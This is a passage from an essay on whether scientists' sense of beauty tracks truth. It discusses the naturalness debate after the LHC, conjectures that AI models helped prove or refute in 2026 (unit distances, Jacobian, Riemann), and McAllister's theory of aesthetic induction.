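Hossenfelder (2018), in *Screams for Explanation*, argues that physicists had no good reason to expect new particles. Like Bain, she objects that nobody knows how probable each value of the parameters was. Physicists typically assume that all values up to the Planck scale were about equally probable. But nobody can check this assumption, because we can observe only one universe, with one set of constants. Under a different assumption, the cancellation might be quite likely.

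One reply is that the exact probabilities don't matter much. *Finetuned Cancellations and Improbable Theories* (2018) describes a moderate position that fine-tuning usually means low probability. If two large numbers are each spread fairly evenly over a wide range, the chance that they agree to one part in 500 is roughly one in 500. Moderate changes to the distribution make little difference, and the cancellation becomes likely only if the distribution is concentrated around the values that cancel. An undiscovered mechanism could favour those values, however, and nobody knows how likely such a mechanism is.

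Fowlie (2026) argues in *It's all in your head* that a probability can express a person's uncertainty about something already fixed, so the naturalness argument does not need a random process that chose the constants. For example, someone who has not calculated the 10,000th binary digit of pi can reasonably give 0 and 1 a probability of one half each. Bayes' theorem then penalises a theory that fits the data only for a narrow range of its parameters, as MacKay showed.

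Fowlie is right that no dice are needed, but his own example shows how much the penalty depends on prior beliefs. He compares two laws for the height of a falling object, one quadratic in time and one with an extra cubic term. If the cubic coefficient could plausibly be as large as about 50 m/s³, four measurements favour the quadratic law by about 120 to 1. If it must be far below 1 m/s³, they favour neither law. Someone who drops a sheet of paper can choose a suitable range because they know that it may flutter, but nobody has comparable experience with the constants of nature. Hossenfelder's objection therefore leaves the size of the penalty open, though it does not make the argument meaningless.

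The philosopher Joshua Rosaler discusses a different objection in Nautilus' *Fine Tuning Is Just Fine*. The physicist Christof Wetterich argued in the 1980s that the cancellation in the Higgs boson's mass is an accident of how it is calculated. Similarly, one could calculate the distance between two museums in New York by subtracting their distances from the Hollywood sign in Los Angeles. Two large numbers would nearly cancel, but only because of a poor choice of reference point. This argument is a good answer to versions of the problem that involve only the Standard Model and an arbitrary cutoff. It is less convincing if very heavy particles exist, because their masses are not a choice of reference point.

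Profumo (2026), in *What Naturalness Measures*, agrees with Hossenfelder about probabilities but thinks she rejects too much. 't Hooft's rule about symmetry is not a statement about probability, and neither is the idea that physics at different scales is largely separate. Profumo credits successes such as the charm prediction to reasoning of this kind. But he says that 't Hooft's rule sets no threshold for acceptable tuning. Physicists could not have used the rule alone to predict superpartners near 1 TeV. To get a mass, they had to decide how much cancellation was too much, and Hossenfelder attacks this step.

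### Whether the failure threatens more than supersymmetry

Williams takes naturalness to mean that different scales are largely separate, and thinks that physicists had good reason to expect new particles. If the Higgs boson's mass does depend on the details of high-energy physics, that is unusual and needs an explanation.

Physicists constantly assume that small-scale details are not arranged in some special way. When they predict that milk will mix into coffee, for example, they ignore the rare arrangements of molecules that would make it separate again. The philosopher David Wallace argues that if naturalness simply fails in particle physics, physicists have no reliable reason to make this assumption elsewhere. Hossenfelder (2019) quotes and disputes this argument in *The LHC has broken physics, according to this philosopher*.

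Hossenfelder replies that he confuses two different cases. Physicists can observe many cups of coffee and check that their assumptions about molecules give correct predictions, but they cannot do the same for the constants of nature. She adds that the Standard Model has explained all the data from the LHC, so any criterion it fails must be at fault.

Her reply seems enough to show that we can still describe coffee without knowing the physics of much higher energies. It doesn't fully answer Williams, who asks why the Higgs boson's mass in particular should be so sensitive to that physics. But the question arises only if heavier particles that affect the Higgs boson exist, and the LHC has not shown that they do.

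Giudice's views changed as the results came in. Fischer quotes him as writing in 2008 that a failure of naturalness "would signal a breakdown of the philosophy" behind theories of limited range. After the first results, he called naturalness a very useful tool but not a necessary condition for such theories. In *The Dawn of the Post-Naturalness Era* (2017), he wrote that particle physics was in crisis and needed new guiding principles. As Dijkstra explains, one possibility Giudice raised was that the history of the universe, rather than a new symmetry, set the Higgs boson's mass.

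Peskin thinks it is too early for a revolution. He suspects that ordinary quantum field theory, the framework of the Standard Model, may still contain an answer that nobody has thought of. Giudice is right that the most popular natural theories are in trouble, but we can't tell from their failure which principle should replace naturalness.

### The Higgs boson still lacks an explanation

For Peskin, the main problem has always been that the Standard Model doesn't explain why μ² is negative, rather than the large cancellation. The Higgs field gives particles mass only because μ² is negative, but physicists just put in the value that fits. They can explain a similar change of state in a superconductor or a magnet from the behaviour of atoms and electrons, and Peskin wants an explanation of this kind for the Higgs field.

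Peskin liked supersymmetry because it offered an explanation for why μ² is negative. The top quark's strong interaction with the Higgs field can drive μ² below zero in a supersymmetric theory. Theories with a composite Higgs boson or extra dimensions can do the same by other means. All these theories need new particles, and Peskin still finds them compelling. He criticises theorists who now say that they never really predicted discoveries at the LHC.

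This version of the problem remains after the LHC's results, because the sign of μ² is still unexplained. It also avoids Hossenfelder's objection about probabilities. She agrees that explaining a constant would be interesting, but doubts that it is a promising goal, because there may be no explanation. Peskin's demand is reasonable as a research aim, but it is little help in predicting how heavy the new particles should be. He admits that existing theories with particles just out of reach look artificial and too complicated.

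Dimopoulos favours a different explanation, which builds on Weinberg's argument about the cosmological constant. It assumes that there are many universes with different constants, and that observers need both light and heavy atomic nuclei. In 1998 four physicists argued that this requirement could explain why the energy scale of the weak force, and with it the Higgs boson's mass, is so low. Explaining a cancellation would then require no new particles, because observers could exist only in the rare universes where it happened.

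In 2004 Dimopoulos and Nima Arkani-Hamed combined this idea with supersymmetry. In their theory, now known as split supersymmetry, the superpartners without spin are very heavy and those with spin 1/2 stay light. The Higgs boson is no longer natural, but the strengths of the forces still become equal at high energy, and the theory still includes a candidate for dark matter. It also predicts that gluinos could live unusually long, which experimenters can look for. Dimopoulos considers it the most likely explanation, though he admits that the colliders best able to test it may be fifty years away.

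Wells (2025), in *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems*, is unconvinced because, he says, nobody has found an obvious link between a light Higgs boson and the existence of observers after years of trying. Peskin is also unenthusiastic and would find a physical mechanism "much more pleasing", which is partly an aesthetic preference. His better objection is the practical one that physicists have little reason to expect new particles at the next collider if the Higgs boson's mass is an accident of where we live. Dimopoulos makes a good case for exploring the idea, but the idea's support comes mostly from the cosmological constant, and success there does not show that it works for the Higgs boson.

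### Why physicists trusted naturalness

Fischer suggests that particle physicists justified naturalness partly by what they hoped to learn, whereas scientists usually justify a principle by what they already know. Naturalness led to several promising theories, and physicists trusted it more because those theories seemed to work. Newton's laws of motion were also controversial at first, and gained support from the physics they made possible.

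Supersymmetry was especially important because the convergence of the forces' strengths at high energies and the existence of dark matter also supported it. Naturalness gave physicists a reason to expect superpartners at the LHC, and supersymmetry's theoretical success made naturalness more credible. Fischer argues that this reasoning was not simply circular, because the theories could have turned out to be inconsistent or to conflict with older experiments. That was a real test, but an easy one for theories that physicists had designed or adapted to be natural. His account explains well why confidence rose before 2012 and fell afterwards, but he does not claim it shows that the confidence was deserved.

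Profumo argues that particle physicists trusted naturalness more than they had grounds to, because it had inherited the prestige of a long tradition that treats beauty as a guide to truth. Profumo cites as evidence their reaction when the expectation failed at the Large Hadron Collider. Scientists normally revise a reasonable expectation when it fails and carry on, but particle physicists spoke of a crisis and questioned the purpose of their field.

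The sense of crisis may have a more practical cause. Physicists had used naturalness to estimate roughly where to look next, and they have no comparable estimate without it. Peskin says that a collider able to reach about ten times the energy of the LHC would cost around $10 billion, and that governments will want to know what it might discover. Losing the best argument for such a machine would alarm physicists even if they had never been certain of naturalness. Profumo's historical explanation may still be partly right, but the reaction to the LHC is weak evidence for it.

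### Whether any result would have counted against naturalness

Wells now describes the expectation of superpartners at the LHC as "more a hope rather than a rigorous theorem". He thinks physicists chose 1 TeV because fine-tuning began to make them uncomfortable at that mass. To refute natural supersymmetry, they would have to use the mass at which the tuning becomes clearly unacceptable, which he puts at perhaps 1,000 TeV. By the formula for stops, the correction at that mass is at least five million times the actual μ², which roughly matches Wells's definition of extreme tuning as one part in a million.

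Wells is right that nobody had proved superpartners must weigh less than 1 TeV. But if the limit was always 1,000 TeV, naturalness gave physicists little reason to expect a discovery at the LHC. They cannot use the lower limit to argue for building a collider and then use the higher one to explain away its failure to find superpartners.

Lowering the expectation of new particles after the LHC has found none reduces how much that result counts against naturalness. Suppose that in 2008 a physicist was 70% confident in naturalness. She thought the LHC had an 80% chance of finding new particles if naturalness was right and a 5% chance if it was wrong. When the LHC finds none, her confidence should fall to 33%. But if she then revises the 80% estimate to 20%, her confidence falls only to 66%.

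Such a revision is sometimes justified, for example if someone finds a mistake in the original calculation. In this case, much of the change was in how much tuning physicists would tolerate. By 2008, after an earlier collider had failed to find superpartners, many had accepted tuning of a few per cent, and some now accept far more. In the CERN Courier interview *Understanding naturalness* (2019), Craig said that the acceptable amount had changed over time. No known law sets a limit on tuning, so physicists can always raise their own. Each time they do so without a new reason, the next prediction deserves less trust.

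Craig also said that discovering new particles near 1 TeV with some connection to the top quark would be strong evidence for naturalness. If none appear, he said, the Standard Model may be unnatural, naturalness arguments may be irrelevant, or physicists may not have recognised the signs of naturalness. He compared this to the search for dark matter, which has ruled out particular candidates but not dark matter itself.

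The comparison is too generous, because astronomers have independent evidence for dark matter from its gravity. Treating the two outcomes so differently is also a problem. If finding new particles would have been strong evidence for naturalness, then by the rules of probability, not finding them must be at least some evidence against it. Wells accepts this for the theories themselves, which he says are now less probable than before.

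The LHC's results therefore count heavily against the prediction that superpartners have masses near 1 TeV. They count less against the general idea that very precise cancellations have explanations, which no collider could refute, since an explanation might involve heavier particles or no new particles at all. Even a 100 TeV collider, which physicists are considering, could not produce superpartners at Wells's limit of 1,000 TeV. For such a machine to test naturalness, physicists would have to say before it starts which masses they expect and how much confidence they would lose if it found no such particles.

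## How often mathematicians' favoured conjectures have turned out true

Mathematics should give a clearer record than physics of how often attractive statements turn out to be true, because a single counterexample makes a conjecture false for good. Physicists, by contrast, could keep their faith in naturalness after the LHC found no superpartners by tolerating more fine-tuning. Conjectures also appear in print before anyone knows the answer, so it is harder to misremember what people believed.

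### Why mathematicians believe statements they cannot prove

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it, but Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, says he understands pretty well why it is true. His reason is that the primes behave much as if they were scattered at random. For example, about one in seven odd numbers close to a million is prime. Of the 250,000 pairs of odd numbers that add up to a million, about one in 49, or 5,100, should therefore consist of two primes by chance. The actual number is 5,402. The expected number keeps growing for larger even numbers, so it would be astonishing if one of them had no such pair.

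Numerical evidence can also mislead. The logarithmic integral, a standard estimate of the number of primes below x, is slightly too high for every large x that anyone has checked directly. In 1914 the English mathematician J. E. Littlewood proved that it is sometimes too low. The smallest known example is near 10³¹⁶, which is far too large for a direct count.

Mathematicians also trust a statement because something similar is true in a related setting, or because it is short and would explain a lot. These reasons are hard to separate, because a simple pattern in the first few cases suggests an elegant statement, and the elegance then encourages people to check more cases and look for analogies. If the statement proves true, we cannot tell how much its elegance helped people guess it.

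### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, often with a cash prize. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them in an online database. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* tracks how many have answers. The latest count is from 17 October 2026.

| Status | Problems |
|---|---|
| Proved | 336 |
| Disproved | 139 |
| Otherwise solved | 101 |
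| Open or unresolved | 645 |
| All | 1,221 |

Of the 475 statements that mathematicians had proved or disproved, 139 (29%) were false. This figure is too crude to show that elegance and experience helped, though one might expect something closer to half if they had not.

Many of the entries were questions, which people can ask without expecting either answer. Whether the result counts as a proof or a disproof then depends on the wording. For example, Bloom's entry on primitive sets, in which no number divides another, is the question of whether a certain sum is largest for the set of all primes. Jared Lichtman proved that it is. If the question had been whether any primitive set has a larger sum than the primes, the same theorem would have counted as a disproof.

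Bloom also had to choose the most sensible version of some problems that Erdős had stated unclearly, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. In a discussion archived by the Lean community (2026), he said the status labels are summaries and are sometimes somewhat arbitrary. For instance, someone may prove a statement for all large numbers but leave a finite, enormous calculation for the rest, and whether that counts as solved is partly a matter of taste.

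The settled problems are not a random sample either. A false statement with a small counterexample may be disproved quickly, while a true one may need a new theory before it can be proved, so 29% could be too high. But it could be too low if some of the unresolved statements are false, with counterexamples that are very hard to find. Disproofs would make up 11% of the whole list if every unresolved problem ended in a proof, and 64% if every one ended in a disproof.

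The sample is also changing. Willems finds that the share of problems resolved rose from 35.5% to 47.2% between September 2025 and October 2026, partly because people began using AI on them and partly because Bloom added entries that already had solutions. Few of the new solutions concerned the most important problems. The research group Epoch AI reports Bloom's estimate that by August 2026 AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems worthy of a high-level journal and of wide interest in their field.

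The count therefore gives a rough failure rate for Erdős's statements as worded in the database, but not for elegant conjectures, because the database does not record which statements anyone found elegant. Estimating that rate would require elegance ratings like those collected in experiments on mathematicians' taste, made before the answers were known. Individual cases provide more evidence about what people believed and why.

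### Unit distances

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because each point has four nearest neighbours and each pair contains two points.

Erdős found a better way to use the grid. A point in a grid has four neighbours at distance 1 but eight at distance √5, because 5 = 1² + 2², either step can be the horizontal one, and each can go in either direction. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √5 puts those eight neighbours at distance 1. The number 65 works even better because it equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Each new prime factor that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of neighbours again.

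| Squared distance | Distance in grid steps | Neighbours at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 8 |
| 5 × 13 = 65 | 8.1 | 16 |
| 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 | 33 | 32 |
| 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 = 32,045 | 179 | 64 |

Each doubling also makes the distance several times longer, so the grid has to be much larger before most points have all their neighbours. As a result, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Under his conjecture, any large enough set of n points has fewer than n^1.01 pairs, and the same holds for any other exponent above 1. The best proved upper limit, from 1984, was much weaker, at about n^(4/3).

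Mathematicians had good reasons to believe the conjecture. Nobody had improved on the grid in almost eighty years. OpenAI (2026) also cites work showing that, in a certain sense, most other ways of measuring distance in the plane obey the same limit. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had also proved one of the conjecture's consequences, that n points always determine nearly n different distances, apart from factors that grow very slowly. The conjecture implies this because n points form about n²/2 pairs, and no distance could occur much more than n times.

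In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the argument, which generalises Erdős's grid. Each grid point (a, b) corresponds to the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In these numbers, the prime 5 splits into the factors 2 + i and 2 − i. Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1. Every prime that splits in this way gives more steps of length 1.

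The new construction replaces these complex numbers with a sequence of increasingly large number systems. In Alon and colleagues' example, the single prime 101 splits into more factors in each successive system, and the number of steps of length 1 grows exponentially. The elements of each system form a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions, and the final step projects part of this lattice onto the plane. The numbers of points and pairs both grow exponentially, but the number of pairs grows faster. For example, if each increase in dimension multiplied the number of points by 100 and the number of pairs by 110, n points would have about n^1.02 pairs.

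The actual gain is smaller. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the remarks, showed that the construction can give n^1.014 pairs for infinitely many values of n. This exceeds the 2n pairs given by a plain square grid only when n is greater than about 3 × 10²¹, so drawing points or searching small sets by computer could not have revealed that the conjecture was false.

Noga Alon called the answer surprising and said that nearly everyone in the field had thought about the problem. Gowers had thought about it a little, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. He had been persuaded by Guth and Katz's success, which he expected someone to extend to unit distances. A true consequence is some evidence for a conjecture, but false statements can also have true consequences, and here the consequence was much weaker than the conjecture.

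Erdős always thought the conjecture was true, but he offered $500 for either a proof or a disproof. Bloom thinks Erdős may have suspected that he was missing a construction, because he had seen others find surprising ones.

The grid's elegance probably contributed to the mistake. According to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), most mathematicians favoured proof over disproof because the construction behind the conjecture was elegant. They also had another reason for confidence, since the grid had gone unbeaten for decades. Alon calls the new construction elegant too. The idea behind the grid deserved mathematicians' admiration, but they were wrong to think that its simplest version was the best.

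### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map moves each point in space to another by formulas that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks a small region around a point. If the determinant is never zero, points that are close enough together never land in the same place. The Jacobian conjecture says that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo the first one, so even points that are far apart never land in the same place.

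The Jacobian conjecture is easy to prove for one variable, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line. Ludwig Kraus stated the two-variable version in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller extended it to any number of variables in 1939. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts that several eminent mathematicians published proofs with subtle errors, and that Stephen Smale put the conjecture on his 1998 list of problems for the next century.

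In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable. To write it compactly, let

p = (1 + xy)²z + y²(4 + 3xy)

The map then sends (x, y, z) to

((1 + xy)p, y + 3xp, 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

Three different points go to (0, 2, 0), which anyone can check by hand.

| Point | p | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
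|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 5) | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 × 1 = 0 | −1 + 3 = 2 | 2 + 3 − 5 = 0 |
| (0, 2, −16) | −16 + 16 = 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 |
| (−1, 2, 8) | 8 − 8 = 0 | −1 × 0 = 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 | −2 − 6 + 8 = 0 |

No map can send (0, 2, 0) back to all three points, so the original map has no inverse. Its Jacobian determinant is still −2 everywhere. This is easy to see at the origin, near which the map is approximately (z, y, 2x). Elsewhere the calculation is longer, but every term containing x, y or z cancels. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the result with proof-checking software on the day it was announced (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

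In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao explains why the map looks like a miracle. For a map of this degree, 1,329 coefficients of the determinant must vanish, but each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would almost certainly have failed.

The idea behind it is simpler. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to write it as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one. The product alone doesn't tell us which of the three pairs produced it. But if we know one pair and change the product slightly, we can follow each factor to find the new pair. Multiplication can therefore be reversed for small changes, provided the two factors share no root, but not overall. The remaining step is to find a part of this multiplication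 map that works on ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that one exists, but says he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation.

Mathematicians' confidence in the conjecture is harder to judge than it was for unit distances. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, records that the specialist Arno van den Essen reported suspicions, without compelling evidence, that it was false for large numbers of variables. For two variables, computations had confirmed the conjecture for polynomials up to degree 100, and that version is still unresolved. Those computations remain correct, but they did not predict the failure in three variables, where the counterexample has degree only seven.

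### Other conjectures settled in 2026

Many refutations from 2026 concerned statements that few people had strongly believed. Gowers suggests calling something a counterexample only if people had good reason to believe the statement it disproves. In August OpenAI announced the first non-sofic group, an algebraic system that finite ones cannot approximate in a certain way, and presented it as a counterexample to the soficity conjecture. Gowers doubts that many experts firmly believed the conjecture, so he would call the group just an example. Opinion was also divided on a network-colouring problem that OpenAI solved at the same time. Gowers had once worked on that problem, in what turned out to be the right direction.

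Mathematicians' expectations were also mixed for the invariant subspace problem. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space maps some line through the origin into itself. The problem was whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles like those of ordinary geometry, maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace containing only zero. Per Enflo and Charles Read had found operators without such a subspace in the wider class of Banach spaces, which need not have angles. Yet in 2023 Enflo posted an argument that the answer for Hilbert spaces was yes.

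In December 2026 Anthropic published a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, found by its model Claude. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) confirms that the computer-checked version concerns Hilbert spaces. The analogy with Banach spaces had suggested the right answer, unlike the analogy with finite dimensions.

The Riemann hypothesis had much stronger support. It says that the zeros of a function closely tied to the primes all lie on one line, apart from a well-understood set. If so, the primes are spread roughly as evenly as random scattering would allow. André Weil had proved a similar statement about curves over finite number systems in the 1940s, and by 2004 computers had checked the first ten trillion zeros. Nearly all experts expected the hypothesis to be true, though Littlewood thought it false. In November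 2026 Alpöge proved it with Claude. Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Alpöge published a computer-checked proof of 17 million lines the same day.

Expert opinion was more divided on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns problems with many variables and a list of rules, each linking two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If all the rules can hold together, a solution is easy to find by guessing one value and following the rules. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard when even a small share of the rules must fail. Telling whether nearly all the rules can hold together or almost none can would then be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

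The unique games conjecture was appealing partly because it would explain so much. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra showed that, if it was true, one standard method would give the best possible approximations for a whole class of optimisation problems. But in 2010 other researchers found an unexpectedly fast algorithm for unique games, which made some people doubt the conjecture. A proof of a weaker version in 2018 persuaded many that it was probably true. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month.

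| Statement | What experts expected | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | Most thought it true | False |
| Jacobian conjecture | Many tried to prove it, some suspected it was false | False for three or more variables |
| Every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace | Divided | False |
| Riemann hypothesis | Nearly all thought it true | True |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Divided | True |

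Five famous cases cannot establish a success rate, and they leave out other conjectures that turned out true that year. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that any network in which no single link holds two parts together has a collection of loops that uses every link exactly twice. In the table, mathematicians' expectations were clearest for unit distances and the Riemann hypothesis, and only one of the two was right. The Riemann hypothesis had much more evidence behind it, including ten trillion direct tests that it passed.

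### Whether people looked too little for counterexamples

Bloom thinks most people who worked on unit distances were trying to prove the conjecture. He says a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time trying to disprove it, think that generalising the grid was worth the effort, and know enough advanced number theory to see that the required number systems exist, in order to find the counterexample. Few people were likely to meet all these conditions. *Schneier on Security* adds that an expert in that theory who deliberately looked for a counterexample would probably have found one.

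If they are right, the conjecture's long survival was weak evidence for it. Suppose a mathematician initially gives a conjecture a 50% chance of being true. If past searches had an 80% chance of finding a counterexample were the conjecture false, their failure should raise her confidence to 83%. If hardly anyone has looked, and that chance was only 10%, her confidence should rise to just 53%. Decades of failed attempts to prove a statement may even count slightly against it, since people are more likely to find a proof of a true statement than of a false one.

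The number theorist Kevin Buzzard is more sceptical about neglect as a general explanation. Alexander Grothendieck asked whether a rule about ordinary groups also holds for group schemes, a generalisation from geometry. For a group with four elements, the rule is that combining four copies of any element gives the identity, the element that changes nothing. In July 2026, about sixty years later, AI found a counterexample, a group scheme of order 4. Buzzard recalls in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that a colleague took the ease of the discovery as a sign that people had not spent enough time on the question. Buzzard had once worked hard on it for a week, and he thought his colleague was in denial.

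A week of one person's time is not much evidence either way. The Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, which concerns flows in networks, is better evidence against the idea that mathematicians simply avoided looking for counterexamples. It was about thirty years old when AI helped to refute it. A mathematician who had spent many weeks on it said that he had tried both to prove and to disprove it, and he believed that almost all experts on such flows had thought about it. People had also published several ideas for constructing a non-sofic group, which is further evidence against neglect.

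Trying to prove a statement can also help with finding a counterexample. Gowers points out that someone attempting a proof may find a simpler statement that would imply the original. If the simpler statement is false, the way it fails may suggest a counterexample to the original. Mathematicians may therefore still have been learning where a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture might be, even though their many proofs of it failed.

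Gowers offers another explanation for the run of refutations. AI models can draw on a great deal of mathematics and try many approaches that probably won't work. This is especially useful for finding unusual examples, and it would produce more refutations even if mathematicians had divided their time sensibly. Tao's *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample* (2026) discusses a counterexample to another conjecture, about copies of a signal shifted in time and frequency. But successful searches get publicity, while the many searches for counterexamples to true statements find nothing to report. The number of refutations in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what share of conjectures are false.

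People have also found surprising counterexamples without AI. Quanta Magazine describes how Giles Gardam in 2021 disproved the unit conjecture, a statement more than eighty years old about which elements of certain algebraic systems have inverses. After the unit distance result, four mathematicians including Bloom used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, which said that a set of numbers must have either many different sums or many different products. The counterexample uses real numbers, and the version for whole numbers is still open. Once mathematicians knew that such constructions could work, they quickly found another use for them, which supports Bloom's view that wrong expectations had kept people away from this approach.

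Neglect therefore seems a good explanation for unit distances but is unproven for most other cases. Researchers could test it more widely by asking mathematicians, before a problem is settled, how likely they think the statement is to be true and how much time they have spent trying to disprove it. If neglect is common, then among conjectures believed with equal confidence, those that few people have tried to disprove should fail more often than those that have survived a serious search for counterexamples.

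## How scientists' taste is formed, and experiments on whether it tracks truth

Weinberg compared a physicist's sense of beauty to an expert's eye for racehorses, which comes from seeing many horses and learning what winners look like. If scientists learn their taste from past results, how much to trust it depends on which results they have seen. In his 1996 book, McAllister developed this idea into a theory of how taste changes, which he calls aesthetic induction.

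### How success changes taste

McAllister thinks the historical evidence contradicts two simpler views. The first is that a scientist's sense of beauty has nothing to do with whether theories work, in which case the history of science would show no regular connection between beauty and success. The second is that calling a theory beautiful is just a way of saying that it works, in which case the two judgements could never disagree.

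Under McAllister's rule, physicists' liking for a feature of theories grows in proportion to the success of the theories that have had it. Suppose some theories let physicists picture the processes they describe, and these theories predict experiments well. Physicists then come to like theories they can picture, so they favour such theories when comparing new ones and expect them to succeed too. If abstract theories later predict better, physicists slowly lose their attachment to pictures and begin to find abstraction attractive.

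Scientists' taste depends on past theories, so it lags behind new ones. This hardly matters while each successful theory resembles the last, because scientists then usually like the theory that works best. But when a theory succeeds with features that nobody has yet learned to like, some scientists follow the evidence while others keep to the old taste. McAllister defines a scientific revolution as this kind of break with established taste. He therefore counts Kepler's ellipses as a revolution but not Copernicus's system, which kept the circles that astronomers already admired. He also counts quantum theory, which made physicists give up picturing atomic processes, but not relativity.

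He finds the same pattern in architecture. The Washington Monument, finished in 1884, is a marble obelisk in an ancient Egyptian style. The Eiffel Tower was finished only five years later, but its iron frame looked unlike anything people had learned to admire. Iron buildings became widely popular once their usefulness was clear.

*Truth and Beauty in Scientific Reason* (McAllister, 1989) separates signs of truth, such as accurate predictions, from signs of beauty, such as simplicity and symmetry. Scientists have always used the signs of truth in much the same way, but what they mean by simplicity or symmetry keeps changing. The chemist John Dalton, for instance, thought that elements combine in the simplest possible proportions, so he took the formula of water to be HO instead of H₂O.

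McAllister claims only that if some feature of theories correlates with success, scientists who keep learning from the record through aesthetic induction will eventually find it. If no feature does, no other method could find one either. Aesthetic induction therefore does not guarantee that beautiful theories are true.

Even this modest claim depends on scientists remembering failures. Suppose they have tried 100 symmetrical theories, of which 5 succeeded, and 10 unsymmetrical ones, of which 1 succeeded. The unsymmetrical theories succeeded more often (10% against 5%). But a student who learns only about the successes will see five symmetrical theories for each unsymmetrical one, and will probably conclude that symmetry is a good sign. She may then work on symmetrical theories and add to their successes, so the preference can persist even if it is mistaken.

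### Liking what is familiar

In *Beauty, a Road to the Truth?*, the philosopher Kuipers connects aesthetic induction with the mere-exposure effect, in which people tend to like something more after seeing or hearing it repeatedly. Psychologists have found this effect with music, paintings, Chinese characters and advertisements. After many repetitions the liking often falls again, probably because people get bored.

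Kuipers suggests that scientists' taste comes from a stronger version of this effect. A theory's success would act as a reward that makes scientists like it more, and their small changes to the theory would delay boredom. He says he knew of no experiments on either condition, so this part of his account is conjecture.

He also separates growing fond of a feature from inferring that theories with that feature will succeed, two processes that McAllister's theory combines. Only the inference involves evidence. The ordinary exposure effect doesn't depend on a theory's success, so a physicist who meets the same untested theory in lectures and papers for twenty years may come to find it beautiful because it is familiar.

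An experiment by Hayn-Leichsenring and colleagues (2021) is consistent with this. *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (Sa, Alcock and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment, in which forty undergraduates, half of them studying mathematics, sorted 64 equations into nine piles from least to most aesthetic. Both groups gave higher ratings to equations they already knew. This might be an effect of exposure, but teachers may also choose to teach the more attractive equations.

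If taste comes from experience, scientists in different fields should have different tastes. Kuipers contrasts Weinberg, who admired theories whose consequences seem inevitable, with the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who most enjoyed diversity and unrepeatable accidents. Both agreed that beauty mattered in their work, but each admired what his own science is full of. This fits the idea that experience forms taste well, though people may also choose a science because it suits their taste.

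Kuipers argues that beauty can lead to the truth to the extent that the truth has features we have already come to like. He thinks an attractive feature can count in a theory's favour much as an extra explained fact does, but that scientists should rely on it less, because it is harder to show that the true theory must have that feature. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the true theory has the features physicists now like.

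### Preferences that success does not change

A published criticism of McAllister's theory of aesthetic induction is that it explains fashions better than lasting preferences. Mechanical models, for example, went in and out of favour much as the theory would predict. But scientists and mathematicians have preferred simplicity since ancient Greece, through every revolution. That preference alone does not contradict the theory, because simple theories have often succeeded.

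Mathematicians' lasting dislike of complicated methods is a more serious problem for McAllister's theory. One such method is proof by cases, which divides a statement into cases and checks each one. These proofs are as certain as any other, and Euler and Gauss both obtained important results with their help. McAllister's theory implies that centuries of success should have made them attractive, yet Hardy wrote that real mathematicians tend to despise them. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, they used a computer to check almost 2,000 cases, and mathematicians still cite their proof as an example of ugly mathematics. McAllister has conjectured that mathematicians will come to like computer-assisted proofs as they get used to accepting them, but the history of proof by cases suggests that they may accept such proofs without ever liking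 them.

McAllister partly answers this by separating the form of simplicity that scientists value from the amount of it. The form can change with experience, for example from circular orbits to a small number of basic principles, but scientists can always prefer more of whichever form they currently value. This explains how a preference for simplicity could survive every revolution, but not why a method that has worked for centuries remains unpopular.

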